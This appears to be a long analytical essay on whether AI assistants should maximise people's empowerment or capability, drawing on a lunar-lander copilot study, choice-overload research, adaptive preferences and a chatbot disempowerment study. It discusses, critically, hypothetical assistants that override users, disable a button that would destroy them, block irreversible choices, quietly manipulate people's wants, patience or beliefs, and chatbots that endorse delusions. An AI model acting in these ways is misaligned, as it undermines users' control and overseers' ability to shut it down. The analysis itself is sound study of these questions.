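The option of calling an ambulance is worth having even if nobody ever calls one. But people want most options in order to use them, and using one usually removes others. While Maria waits at the stop on a Sunday morning, she has 2 bits of capability because she can choose among her four buses. Once she has left on the coast bus, she can go only to the coast, and her score for the day is 0. An assistant that maximised her capability at every moment would keep her at the stop.

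Taking one bus removes Maria's other options for only a day, since all four buses run again next Sunday. Spending savings or signing a lease removes options for longer, and some choices remove them for good. A maximiser may therefore obstruct the uses that make options worth having. This problem arose in one of the first experiments with a capability assistant and real users.

### An early experiment with a lunar lander

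Du and colleagues did not have their assistants maximise capability alone. Their general reward has two parts:

R = R_original + c × E

R_original covers whatever the designers can specify without knowing the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. E is the person's empowerment, weighted by c.

In the grid of heavy blocks, Du and colleagues estimated E by simulating 1,000 sequences of events and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end positions. The person always reached the goal when the assistant used this estimate. When the assistant instead treated every square as a possible goal, the person succeeded 50% of the time in the centre of the grid and 90% in a corner. They add that switching to maximising capability could have rescued the failed trials, because moving the block off the goal square would have given the waiting person more places to go.

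The grid hardly tested whether an assistant would obstruct the use of an option, because a person who had reached the goal square could step off it again. The video game Lunar Lander was a better test. The player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags, which most people find very hard. Du and colleagues added a copilot that could observe the craft's movements and the player's last 20 inputs, but not where the flags were. It replaced an input only if it rated that input clearly worse than the best available one. R_original rewarded landing in the right place, and E was a bonus for keeping the craft controllable.

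The researchers first tried bonus weights from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated players, and 0.001 worked best. One simulated player, which chose a wrong action 30% of the time, landed successfully in 30.7% of games with the bonus and 8.5% without it. Another, which tended to repeat its last action, did about equally well with or without it.

Then 20 people each played 50 games with a copilot trained with the bonus and 50 with a copilot trained without it. The researchers varied the order and did not tell the players how the copilots differed. The players landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it, a difference far too large to be due to chance. They also found parts of the task easier with the bonus. They said the craft was steadier but that they had less control over the side thrusters.

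The copilot prioritised keeping the craft stable more as the researchers raised the weight. When they set it too high, the copilot tended to "override the pilot and focus only on hovering in the air". Hovering leaves a player many options, but the goal of the game was to land the craft.

### Whether an exact measure would land

The bonus in the lander study only roughly approximated empowerment. Computing true empowerment would have been too slow for training alongside a human player, so the researchers simulated ten flights with random thrusts from each state and used the variance of the final positions. The hovering might therefore be a measurement failure, like the withdrawn bus in Maria's timetable, in which case we couldn't conclude anything from it about accurate measures.

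That is probably true of the copilot's overriding. Random thrusts show what the craft can do, regardless of who is flying it. An exact measure of the player's own control would count only the differences her inputs make after the copilot has filtered them. If the copilot overrides every input, she has 0 bits of control, so the copilot would score nothing for the craft's stability.

The refusal to land is harder to blame on the stand-in, because a successful landing ends the game. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) points out that every action in a terminal state leads to the same state, so empowerment there is zero. The paper counts this in favour of empowerment, since an agent that avoids such states stays alive. But empowerment is also zero after a safe landing, so the agent has the same reason to avoid one.

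A simple model shows how strong the effect is. Suppose that at each step the player can move left, move right, stay where she is or land. The copilot maximises her exact one-step empowerment, added up over the rest of the game with a discount factor γ of 0.9. If it blocks landing, she has three possible outcomes at every step, or about 1.58 bits, and the total is

1.58 / (1 − 0.9) = 15.8 bits

If it allows landing, she has four outcomes and 2 bits per step, but only until she lands. If she lands with probability p at each step, the total is

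2 / (1 − 0.9 × (1 − p))

A player who lands at the first opportunity scores only 2 bits. Allowing her to land gives the higher total only if p, the probability that she lands, is below about 3%, so the copilot leaves the option open only if she is unlikely to use it. An exact measure would probably have produced a copilot that interfered less, letting the player steer in any direction except down.

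### Obeying an irreversible command

Goal-attainment power might avoid this problem, because landing would be one of the player's possible goals. Heitzig and Potham expect their system to hesitate before carrying out an irreversible command but eventually obey. If it never obeyed, the person could not attain the goal behind the command, so that goal would add nothing to her power.

They work out how often the system should ask for confirmation. Suppose a person must state her choice k times in a row before the system acts, and she gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time. If her answers are mixed, she starts again. Her capability of getting what she wants is then

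C = γ^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ^k (1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k))

The numerator is the discounted probability of k right answers in a row, and the denominator allows for starting again. With γ = 0.99 and a 10% error rate, C is 0.891 if the system obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two. It therefore asks once, which seems sensible, since a user who has told an assistant to delete all her photographs may welcome being asked to confirm.

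However, the calculation doesn't show that the system will always obey, because it lets the system choose how many confirmations to require but not whether to refuse for ever. It also assumes that the system gives no weight to the person's future power. A system that does has a second reason to delay, since an irreversible act ends the person's ability to change her mind. Heitzig and Potham (2025) say that the number of confirmations grows as the system becomes more patient.

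Heitzig and Potham (2025) also show that the system may refuse for ever to let a person destroy it. In their model, the system can disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Destroying the system is among the person's possible goals, so disabling the destroy button reduces her power. But the system also helps her attain other goals, and destroying it would end that help permanently. For most settings of the model, the system disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. It leaves the destroy button working only if it considers the person very unlikely to press it. The copilot in the simple lander model treats landing the same way.

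People would sometimes want an assistant to resist an irreversible choice. In a comment on Jacob Cannell's essay, Zhao raises the case where a person wants to die and the AI won't allow it. Cannell replies that preventing suicide is the right result, because nearly everyone who wants to die would prefer to have their suffering relieved if that were possible. His reply is convincing when relief is possible, but less so for a terminally ill patient whose suffering nobody can relieve, and several countries allow assisted dying.

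### Spending and committing

Zhao's other examples are less extreme. Tourists choose to travel deep into the ocean in a submarine, where they can do very little until it surfaces, and protesters choose to be tied to a tree, where they can do even less. Zhao concludes that people sometimes want to commit themselves to a decision and its consequences, even when this reduces their empowerment.

Cannell answers that most of what looks like spending empowerment is converting one kind into another. The submarine passenger exchanges money for knowledge and a story that will interest others, and money spent on an evening with friends strengthens friendships. He accepts that a few cases are pure spending, such as eating an expensive meal at home alone.

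Conversion certainly happens, but an accurate measure would count only the part of the trip that makes the passenger more capable afterwards. If an assistant could get her the same knowledge and an equally good story from a documentary and a dinner party, it would have no reason to let her take the trip, even though most passengers would still want to see the sea floor.

Promises are a harder case, because a promise is useful only if it removes options. Suppose Ann promises to sing a solo at the choir's June concert. The choir can now plan its programme, and Ann has a solo that nobody would have given her without the promise. Heitzig and Potham similarly expect their own system to make binding commitments, because people can plan better when they know how it will behave. So making a promise can raise the score on an accurate measure.

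An assistant that maximises a person's capability is less likely to favour keeping a promise. Suppose Ann has promised to sing in a concert and the choir has printed the programme. The assistant could raise her capability score by quietly finding a substitute singer and drafting an excuse, which would give her two options for that evening instead of one. Her promise would mean less if she always had a way out of it, even one she never used. An assistant that looked further ahead would protect her reputation, because people stop trusting someone who breaks promises. It would then have a reason to stop her from breaking the promise openly, but not to stop looking for excuses that nobody would see through.

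### The argument about the horizon

Cannell responds to the example of the hovering copilot that the game is too short to show how empowerment behaves over a long period, and that hovering maximises only short-term empowerment. In a more realistic version, the craft would have limited fuel, running out would mean a fatal crash, and the pilot could live for years on the mission after landing. Landing safely would then be the plan with the most empowerment.

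Cannell is right that landing becomes the best plan in his version, where the pilot can do more on the ground than in the air and the copilot needs a long horizon to count this. But a longer horizon alone isn't enough to change the result. In the simple model, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the copilot less willing to allow a landing, and the threshold for p falls from about 3% to 0.3%. A player who wants to land at once can do so only if γ is below about 0.21, when the copilot ignores nearly everything beyond the next step. Limited fuel wouldn't help much either, because the copilot could hover until the fuel was almost gone.

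The same distinction appears in a savings example. Maria has £10,000 in an account that pays 5% a year, and her assistant measures her capability by how much she could afford at the horizon. She is considering two ways of spending £2,000. Insulating her flat would cut her bills by £400 a year, and she would save that money. A cruise with her sister would bring her no money.

| Plan | Savings after 2 years | Savings after 10 years |
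|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | £11,025 | £16,289 |
| Insulate the flat | £9,640 | £18,062 |
| Take the cruise | £8,820 | £13,031 |

The assistant opposes both the insulation and the cruise when its horizon is two years. If the horizon is ten years, it recommends the insulation, which overtakes spending nothing after about six years. But the cruise looks worse, because the gap between it and spending nothing grows from £2,205 to £3,258. A longer horizon corrects the mistake about the insulation because that spending produces capability later. It cannot do the same for the cruise, because Maria would be spending the money on a holiday with her sister rather than on later capability.

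A long horizon also helps when options come back by themselves. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested this in a grid where the person's target was at the end of a dead-end corridor. At short horizons, their assistant blocked the entrance if it gave enough weight to the person's future choices, because someone in a dead end has few places to go. With a horizon of 12 steps, effectively unlimited on such a small grid, it moved out of the way. A person can walk into the dead end and out again within 12 steps, so going in removes none of their options over that period.

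When Franzmeyer and colleagues tested Du and colleagues' method on the same grid, a longer horizon made it worse. The assistant left the corridor clear at horizons of 1 or 2 steps and blocked it at every horizon from 3 to 12. In a second test, where it had to hold a door open, it succeeded only at horizons from 2 to 5. A horizon of 2 was therefore the only one that worked in both tests, and the original method's setting of 10 failed both. They suspect the method's stand-in for empowerment is the cause, because it partly counts the assistant's own options. Their results support Cannell's claim that an assistant can block a goal through short-sightedness, but also show that a designer can't rely on setting the horizon as long as possible.

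### When the later date never comes

In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022), which includes Cannell's replies, Steven Byrnes objects that an AI valuing only people's power would never want them to "cash in" that power for friendship, beauty, fun and so on. Cannell imagines two stages, in which the AI first makes people powerful and they then use that power as they like. Byrnes replies that the AI would foresee this during the first stage, while it could still prevent it.

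Cannell suggests a fixed date. If an AI were built to maximise people's empowerment in 2048, its objective would not depend on what they did with that power in 2049. Byrnes agrees that this would avoid the problem. The problem would remain if the date kept moving forward, because the AI would always favour people keeping their power for later over using it now.

In Maria's case, an assistant with a rolling ten-year horizon advises against the cruise this year and, by the same calculation, again next year. After twenty years of spending nothing, she has £26,533 and has never been on the cruise. With a fixed date ten years away, she can go once the date has passed, if her sister is still well enough to travel. But the assistant becomes more short-sighted as the date approaches. Two years before it, the assistant would advise against insulating the flat, because it would count only the two-year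 figures. Zhao similarly points out that any cut-off makes the AI short-sighted if it is too short, and stops the AI from ever letting people spend their money if it is too long.

How much this matters depends on what the assistant controls. Maria can ignore advice and book the cruise herself, whereas the lander's copilot could change her inputs to the thrusters. An assistant that manages her bank account is somewhere in between.

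### Modelling short-term wants separately

Cannell notes that people feel torn between spending and saving. He proposes to settle this conflict by adding a learned model of their short-term wants, and the AI would also learn how heavily they discount the future. He expects short-term wants to be much easier to model than long-term values. This is plausible for the cruise, because Maria can say she wants to go. Byrnes welcomes the addition, but suspects that a good enough model of what people want would make the empowerment part unnecessary or even harmful.

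The solution also requires an exchange rate between capability and short-term wants. If doubling Maria's savings counts as one more bit of capability, the cruise reduces her capability by log2(10/8), or about 0.32 bits, at either horizon. The assistant will recommend the cruise only if the model of her short-term wants assigns it a value greater than that of 0.32 bits. Someone has to choose the exchange rate, because even an accurate measurement of capability can't determine it.

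The lander's copilot already had an objective of this form. R_original rewarded landing, E rewarded control, and the weight c set how much control counted relative to landing. With c at 0.001, the copilot helped people land, but when c was too high, it kept them in the air. Du and colleagues could find a good weight because they knew the aim was landing and could count how often each copilot achieved it, whereas an assistant managing Maria's savings has no such count.

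## Having options and feeling better off

Experienced value is how good a person's life or situation feels to them while they live it. Capability doesn't include this, so a record of Maria's savings doesn't show what a week at sea with her sister would be like for her. Preference satisfaction doesn't include it either, because people can want things that turn out to feel bad.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, separated "decision utility", the weight an outcome carries when someone chooses, from "experienced utility", how good or bad the outcome feels. They built the second from moments. If v_t is how good moment t feels, then

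Experienced value of an episode = Σ v_t, over all its moments

An experiment by Kahneman and other colleagues shows that people may choose an option that is worse by this sum. Volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly but still hurt. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more, yet most volunteers chose to repeat the longer one. They seem to have judged the trials from memory, and the longer one ended less painfully.

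Maria might make a similar mistake about her flat. Suppose an hour alone at home scores 5 points for her, an hour on a day trip 7 and an hour with her sister 8. Before the move, she saw her sister for two hours on five afternoons a week. Over four weeks, that added 120 points to what she would have had alone. Now she goes out for eight hours every Sunday. In four weeks she takes three day trips and visits her sister once, which adds only 72 points. She may still say she prefers the new flat when asked, because a day in the hills is easier to recall than another afternoon with her sister.

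### Long menus

The best-known evidence that extra options can make people feel worse comes from Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000). They set up a tasting table at the entrance of an upscale grocery shop, sometimes with 6 exotic jams and sometimes with 24, and gave everyone who stopped a coupon for a dollar off. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of those who saw it bought a jam, compared with 30% of those who saw the small one.

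A shopper who leaves without jam may be perfectly happy, so a second experiment, which asked people how they felt about their choice, is more relevant. People picked a chocolate from either 6 or 30 kinds. Those offered 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it harder and more frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those offered 6. Afterwards, 12% of those offered 30 kinds accepted a box of chocolates instead of money for taking part, compared with 48% of those offered 6.

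Later researchers could not repeat either result. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) describes a jam study in a German supermarket with 504 people, about twice as many as in the original, and a chocolate study. Neither found overload. The paper also combines 63 comparisons from 50 experiments, with 5,036 participants. On average, the large menus did worse than the small ones by 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12).

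An average this close to zero is evidence against the claim that choice makes people miserable, but it also gives little support to the idea that more capability makes them better off. The small menus had 7 options on average and the large ones 34, an increase of about 2.3 bits of empowerment, and people got no measurable benefit from it.

Effects also vary widely around the average. In an experiment by Alexander Chernev in 2003, people chose from 4 or 16 chocolates, and some of them first described their ideal chocolate. Those who had done so preferred their choice 0.36 standard deviations more strongly when it came from the large menu, while the others preferred theirs 0.72 standard deviations more strongly when it came from the small one. In another experiment, a menu of 30 chocolates reduced satisfaction by 1.21 standard deviations when people had to hurry and by 0.08 when they didn't,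 though each comparison involved only 21 people.

Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, found a significant overall effect once they took such conditions into account. Overload is more likely when the options are complicated, the task is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or they want to decide with little effort. Ann already knows that she wants to sing, so a longer list of classes will probably not bother her. Someone with a week to pick one of forty pension funds, each with its own fees and risks, is much more likely to be overloaded.

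Having too little choice is also unpleasant. In *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, people who could choose among 4 or 16 mental health exercises were more satisfied with their decision than people offered only one, and appeared more likely to do an exercise. *Choosing from an Optimal Number of Options* reports that when a menu listed nine teas, people found tea they had chosen tastier than tea someone gave them, but not when it listed three or twelve. A Wikiversity chapter, *Overchoice and motivation* (2023), cites a finding by Reutskaja and colleagues that feeling you have too few options predicts dissatisfaction more reliably than feeling you have too many.

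The first few options seem to matter most, and average attainable utility follows roughly the same pattern. If the options' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from one option to four raises the expected value of the best from 0.5 to 0.8, while going from 7 to 34 adds less than 0.1. Empowerment rises by nearly the same amount in both cases, 2 bits and 2.3 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment will therefore keep adding options well after the person has stopped noticing any benefit.

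### The chance to change one's mind

Capability also rises when a choice stays open. Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert (2002) tested how this affects satisfaction with photography students, who each made two prints and had to give one away. Some had to make a final choice, while others could swap prints within a few days. The students who could not swap ended up liking their print more. People asked to predict the result expected the chance to swap to make no difference, and most wanted that chance when given the choice.

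A student who can swap photographs has 1 bit of capability during those days, and a student who can't has 0. An accurate measure of capability would therefore favour allowing swaps, as would most of the students, even though those who could swap were less happy with their photographs. Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people make the best of what they cannot change, but keep comparing while they can still swap.

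A capability score leaves out the doubt and reduced satisfaction that can come with being able to reverse a choice. These effects don't justify making choices final in general, because liking a photograph a little less is a small loss, and being able to undo a serious mistake can be worth a good deal of doubt.

People also give up money to keep options that do nothing for them. Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely (2004) had players click on doors in a computer game and earn money by clicking again inside the rooms. In one version, doors shrank and eventually vanished if players neglected them. Players kept going back to save their doors, although this used up clicks and the rooms paid about the same on average. Bown, Read and Summers (2003) reported a related "lure of choice", in which people are drawn to options that lead to further choices. Peer Community In Registered Reports (2024) has approved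 a plan to replicate the lure of choice study.

These results weaken one defence of capability, that people must value options because they go to such trouble to keep them. Shin and Ariely's players had a limited number of clicks to waste on keeping options open, but an assistant with more time and money could keep many more open on someone's behalf.

### A limit that allows for mistakes

Heitzig and Potham's limit on the length of menus comes from their model of people's mistakes. Suppose a menu has k options, each of which attains one possible goal, and the person wants one of them. If the wanted option is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, the wanted option has weight e^β and each of the others has weight 1, where β is again how reliably the person picks what they want. The chance of getting what the person wants is then

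C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

All k goals are equally attainable, so goal-attainment power is

log2(k × C^ζ) = log2 k + ζ log2 e^β − ζ log2(e^β + k − 1)

Adding options increases the first term because there are more goals to attain. It also increases the last term, which counts against the total because there are more ways to go wrong. Taking the derivative with respect to k, the gain and the loss balance when

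1 / k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1)

which rearranges to the formula for the limit:

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 2 and ζ = 2 this gives 6.4, or about six options. The table compares that menu with a shorter and a longer one.

| Number of options | Chance of getting the wanted one | Empowerment | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1 bit | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 2.58 bits | 1.09 bits |
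| 24 | 24% | 4.58 bits | 0.50 bits |

Six and 24 are also the sizes of the two jam displays, and the measure rates the smaller one higher. It agrees with the jam study only by coincidence, because in the formula a shopper facing 24 jams chooses the wrong one, while in the shop nearly everyone who saw 24 bought none.

With the 19 options recommended for β = 3, the person gets what she wants only about half the time, and greater reliability doesn't help. Substituting the optimal k into the first equation gives C = e^β / (ζk). As β rises, the recommended menu grows too, so C falls towards one half when ζ = 2 and two-thirds when ζ = 3.

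The calculation doesn't include how choosing feels. Two people with the same error rate get menus of the same length, even if one loves browsing and the other dreads it. Someone who lies awake for a week over a choice and then chooses perfectly loses nothing by this measure except a discount for the delay.

Feelings can still affect the score through the mistakes they cause. Heitzig and Potham suggest that β could depend on the person's situation, which would give the system a reason to create situations in which people choose well. They point to research on classifying mental workload from brain recordings as a way to estimate β. If a crowded menu flustered Maria and she then boarded the wrong bus, such an assistant would shorten the menu, but it would have no reason to do so if she were flustered and still boarded the right bus.

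### The tank and its mirror image

The classic objection to making an assistant maximise experienced value directly is a thought experiment from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A person floats in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain, and a machine gives them whatever experiences they like. They think they are writing a great novel or making a friend, but none of it is happening. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things, be a certain sort of person, and have contact with something deeper than a world people have designed.

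Someone who thinks only experience matters can reply that refusals are poor evidence, because people may distrust the machine or cling to the life they already have. Both explanations are plausible and weaken the example. But an assistant that maximised experience would have reason to plug Maria in while she slept, and people who share Nozick's reaction would think this wronged her even if she never found out and enjoyed every minute.

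A measure of capability would usually give the tank a low score, because a person floating in it has no effect on anything outside. But the score depends on where the designer puts the sensor. Nozick lets people come out every couple of years to choose their next programme from a large library. A measure based only on what they perceive afterwards would count every programme as an option, as it did with the delusion box.

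In the reverse case, an illness leaves Ann unable to enjoy anything, and her assistant gets her a pass to every arts centre in the country. Her capability is now great, since she can sing with any choir she likes, but hardly anyone would exchange an ordinary life for hers.

Sen would say that Ann lacks an important capability, since being happy is one of the things a person can be. A designer could follow him by adding feelings to the list of goals. Suppose the list has two goals for each of eight classes, one of attending it and one of attending and enjoying it. When she was well, Ann could attain all sixteen goals, which gave her 4 bits. Her illness removes the eight goals that involve enjoyment and leaves her with 3 bits. But her assistant can make up the missing bit by finding her eight more classes that she won't enjoy. Adding enjoyment to the goals doesn't help much if an assistant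 can replace it with something else.

### Getting used to very little

People can report contentment even in terrible conditions. Sen used a 1944 survey from India, taken after the Bengal famine, that asked widows and widowers about their health. According to *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), 48.5% of the widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of the widows. Malnutrition was more common among the widows, but a health service that relied on these answers would treat the widowers first.

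A defender of experienced value can reasonably reply that the survey recorded what the widows reported, and that their hungry hours may have felt as bad as anyone's. In that case the remedy is to measure experience better. The reply is weaker if the women had adapted so completely that they did not mind. Their experience would then be fairly good even though they were malnourished. An accurate measure of capability would still show that they could not eat properly.

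Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone has adjusted it to a lack of options in a way that makes it unreliable. Not all adjustment makes a preference unreliable. Gilbert and Ebert's students adjusted to the print they had to keep, and were probably better off for it. Jon Elster distinguishes these cases by how the preference forms. He uses the example of the fox in the fable, who cannot reach the grapes and persuades himself that they are sour. Elster would not object if the fox had knowingly cultivated a taste for fruit that grew lower down.

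Martha Nussbaum thinks we should judge a change in people's preferences by whether they end up wanting things they ought to want, not by whether they noticed the change. An adult who no longer longs to be the world's best opera singer may never have noticed the change, and it is often a good one. She also gives the example of educational videos that made Indian women more aware of their economic options. We consider the change in those women's preferences an improvement because we already value self-respect and economic independence. We would not consider it an improvement if the videos had taught the women to stay hidden at home.

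This requires a theory of what is good for people, which could be wrong. Elizabeth Barnes objects that many disabled people prefer their lives as they are, and that Nussbaum would have to dismiss this preference because they lack something on her list of central capabilities. The method may also be circular, since the list is supposed to come from people with reliable preferences, but a preference counts as reliable only if it fits the list.

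*What are Adaptive Preferences?* distinguishes between preferences that are a bad guide to a person's own well-being and preferences that are a bad guide to what a just society owes them. Serene Khader points out that a widow who gives her food to her children may understand her own interests very well. She may care more about her children than about herself, or expect them to look after her later. In that case her satisfaction doesn't show that she is confused, but it still isn't a reason to give the widowers priority over her.

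An assistant acts for one person, whereas a government divides a health budget among many, so the question about her well-being matters more for the assistant. If it improved the widow's diet to her children's detriment, it could make her life worse by her own considered standard. An assistant that counted options neutrally would also treat a contented disabled person as having a deficit to correct, even if she had thought about it for years and disagreed.

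### What chatbot users approve of

There is now also evidence from AI systems that people can approve of things that harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team used a language model to look for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. They call these outcomes disempowerment.

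The severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot might confirm a delusion or invent information, made up 0.076% of conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of any kind, compared with under 1% of those on software. The chatbot endorsed elaborate stories of persecution in some conversations, and in others it wrote a person's romantic messages word for word, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them.

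To find out what users thought, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations in which someone had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three outcomes got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. When the text showed that harm had occurred, the ratings depended on its kind:

- Users who had taken on false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Some had ended relationships or lost money because of those beliefs, and most remained convinced.
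- Users who had made judgements or taken actions that were not their own gave ratings well below average. Many regretted what they had done. Of messages the chatbot had drafted for them, people said things like "it wasn't me".

A thumbs up is a crude measure of experienced value. It covers a whole conversation, comes only from people who choose to rate, and doesn't show how the same person would have rated a different reply. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which replies people prefer. They had it pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and its picks were disempowering about as often as the replies in general. Training on such a model might do less damage than training on raw ratings, but it wouldn't remove the problem.

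An accurate measure of capability would treat these conversations differently. Goal-attainment power depends on how people would really act, so it would fall for the users who stayed convinced of a conspiracy if their beliefs made them fail at most of what they might try to do, however much they liked the chatbot. Experienced value could miss this while they felt vindicated. Capability has the same advantage with the widows, whose deprivation it registers whether or not they feel it.

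Experience is a better measure than options in the case of the regretted messages. A person who sends a scripted message could have written her own, so her options are the same as before, and only her regret shows that something went wrong. Similarly, Maria could visit her sister more often, so counting her options would miss the loneliness she feels every afternoon.

Some of the people who sent scripted messages presumably never regretted them. They could still have written their own and were pleased with the result, so nothing would count as wrong by either standard, even if the messages expressed nothing they believed.

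## Raising the score by changing the person

An assistant that works with the same person for years could change what they want, what they believe and how they decide. Several measures of capability depend on these, so an assistant can sometimes raise the score by changing the person rather than their surroundings. This differs from tampering with the measure, because the new score is correct.

### Unpredictable people score higher

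Effective empowerment invites this most directly, because it counts the information in what a person actually does. For an action A and a later state S, the information is

I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) is the entropy of the action, or how hard it is to predict beforehand. H(A | S) is how uncertain the action remains once the result is known. The second term can't be negative, so effective empowerment for a single choice never exceeds the entropy of the person's actions.

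Imagine a room with four doors, each of which always leads to a different place. A man who likes to read in the garden takes the garden door 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, by mistake. Anyone who sees where he ends up knows which door he took, so H(A | S) is zero and his score equals the entropy:

−0.97 × log2 0.97 − 3 × 0.01 × log2 0.01 ≈ 0.24 bits

If he picked doors at random, he would score 2 bits. An assistant that can't build a fifth door could therefore raise his score about eightfold by keeping him too tired to notice which door he takes, but he would then reach the garden only one time in four. His score would rise just as much if the assistant introduced him to the other three places and he came to like all four equally, so his effective empowerment is the same after either change.

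This follows from the definition, but the most closely related papers don't quite state it. Ellis and colleagues state the limit and give it as their reason for having the coding assistant write the predictable parts of a program. The assistant learns to suggest the longest continuation whose probability, according to a language model, stays above a threshold, which was about 80% in the simulated tests and 6% in the user study. Because the assistant learned from finished programs, it could not learn to make programmers less predictable.

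Ruiz-Serra and colleagues come closer by calling maximising this kind of information and pursuing a goal "opposite activities", but neither paper says that an assistant could gain by making a person more random. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes an agent's own empowerment as maximising the entropy of its actions while keeping them reliably tied to outcomes. That may be a sensible way for a robot to explore, but it is an odd aim for an assistant to set for another person.

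Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also split the information in a person's actions into a part explained by the person's goals and a part that comes from exploration, noise or chance. Suppose the man's goal varies from day to day, with all four places equally likely, and he still takes the right door 97% of the time. His score is now 2 bits. His goals explain 1.76 of them, and his mistakes account for the other 0.24. If he stops paying attention and picks at random, he still scores 2 bits, but his goals explain none of them. In this case, the assistant neither gains nor loses by confusing him.

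Counting only the part that goals explain would give the assistant a reason to keep him attentive. But that part doesn't measure whether he gets what he wants. In an example with two goals, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues obtain 0.9 bits when a person reaches the chosen goal 90% of the time, and the same 0.9 bits when someone has swapped the two outcomes so that the person never reaches it.

The theorem linking effective empowerment to average reward applies only when the horizon is very long and every state stays reachable. Under those conditions, the direct effects of today's action eventually disappear, so a random choice carries no information about the distant future and adds nothing to the score. At shorter horizons, or when a choice has permanent effects, randomness can raise the score. The theorem also treats the spread of people's goals as fixed. Even at a very long horizon, an assistant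 that could influence goals would have a reason to make them more varied, because someone who always wants the same thing generates no information.

### Counting what someone could do

Maximum empowerment avoids this flaw because it doesn't depend on how the person behaves. As *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, it depends on the state, the available actions and how the world responds to them. The man in the room has 2 bits of empowerment whether he is alert or exhausted, so an assistant gains nothing by tiring him.

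For the same reason, the assistant's score doesn't change if it harms his judgement or helps him choose better. If it frightened him so badly that he never opened a door again, his empowerment would still be 2 bits as long as the doors worked. But this depends on what the designer counts as an available action. If swimming counts only for people who have learned to swim, an assistant can raise even maximum empowerment by teaching someone to swim.

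Goal-attainment power does depend on the person, but different changes raise it. The table assumes that the man is equally reliable whichever place he wants, that ζ = 2, and that there is no discounting. The figures for effective empowerment also assume that he always wants the garden.

| Chance of taking the right door | Effective empowerment | Maximum empowerment | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|
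| 97% | 0.24 bits | 2 bits | 1.91 bits |
| 70% | 1.36 bits | 2 bits | 0.97 bits |
| 25% (random) | 2 bits | 2 bits | −2 bits |

An assistant that maximised a person's goal-attainment power would have reason to keep that person well rested. Heitzig and Potham expect their system to teach people useful skills and give them useful information, though they offer this as an intuition, not a proof. Such teaching is a good argument for letting a measure depend on the person, because an assistant that could never raise its score by changing people would have no reason to teach them anything.

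Changing a person's goal doesn't directly affect their goal-attainment power, because the measure sums over every possible goal. But a person's wants affect what they do next, and so how much power they have later. An assistant that counts later power may still have a reason to change those wants.

### A stronger appetite for power

Maria's assistant advised against the cruise because it would leave her with less money. Refusing to book it would probably start an argument. If the assistant could make her lose interest in cruises instead, she would keep the money and nobody would have obstructed her.

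A reader of Jacob Cannell's essay raised a similar problem by comparing two things an AI might do on a Monday. In the first case, it accumulates resources and gives them to a person on Tuesday to use for the rest of their life. In the second, it brainwashes the person into being hungrier for power, which makes them better at getting resources from Tuesday onwards. The reader thought the first was good and the second bad, but couldn't see how a formula for empowerment would distinguish the two.

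Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people would do better to make the money itself than to turn someone into a better earner. This is plausible for earning. If Maria's assistant can manage investments better than she ever could, training her to be ruthless about money would waste its time. But the reply doesn't cover spending, because however much the assistant earns for her, Maria will have more left if she no longer wants to spend it.

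Another reader pressed this point, predicting that the AI would want to persuade or rewrite people to value power as an end in itself, so that people with very different goals would all end up with the same one. Cannell accepted that an AI might discourage someone from gambling their wealth away, but denied that it would have any reason to change their long-term values. He added that it would have to preserve their identity, because it can't compute a person's future empowerment without recognising the same person in the future. The reader answered that the AI could still change anything about a person that its test of identity ignored.

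Cannell conceded that the AI might have an incentive to bring a person's discount rate closer to its own. This concession is larger than it sounds, because such a change could alter a person's choices while leaving all her long-term aims the same. Suppose Maria gives a pleasure ten years away half the weight of one today, and her assistant makes her more patient, so that she gives it 90% of the weight. She would still want to see her sister and travel, but she would be much more willing to put both off, year after year.

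In his essay, he also accepts that maximising empowerment might eventually remove some human values, though not most. He expects any changes to people's minds to be in their long-term interest, because nearly all long-term aims benefit from power. That defence is reasonable for a change such as better memory, which helps with almost anything. It is weaker for a change that removes one of a person's aims, because the person would no longer use their power to pursue it.

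### False beliefs that help

An assistant can also change what people do by giving them false beliefs about one another. Heitzig and Potham warn that their system might do this when it raises people's power, but this is a hypothesis without formal analysis. They expect it mainly where people who understand one another correctly tend to settle into a bad outcome, and where nobody has a reason to stick to the outcome that is best for the group.

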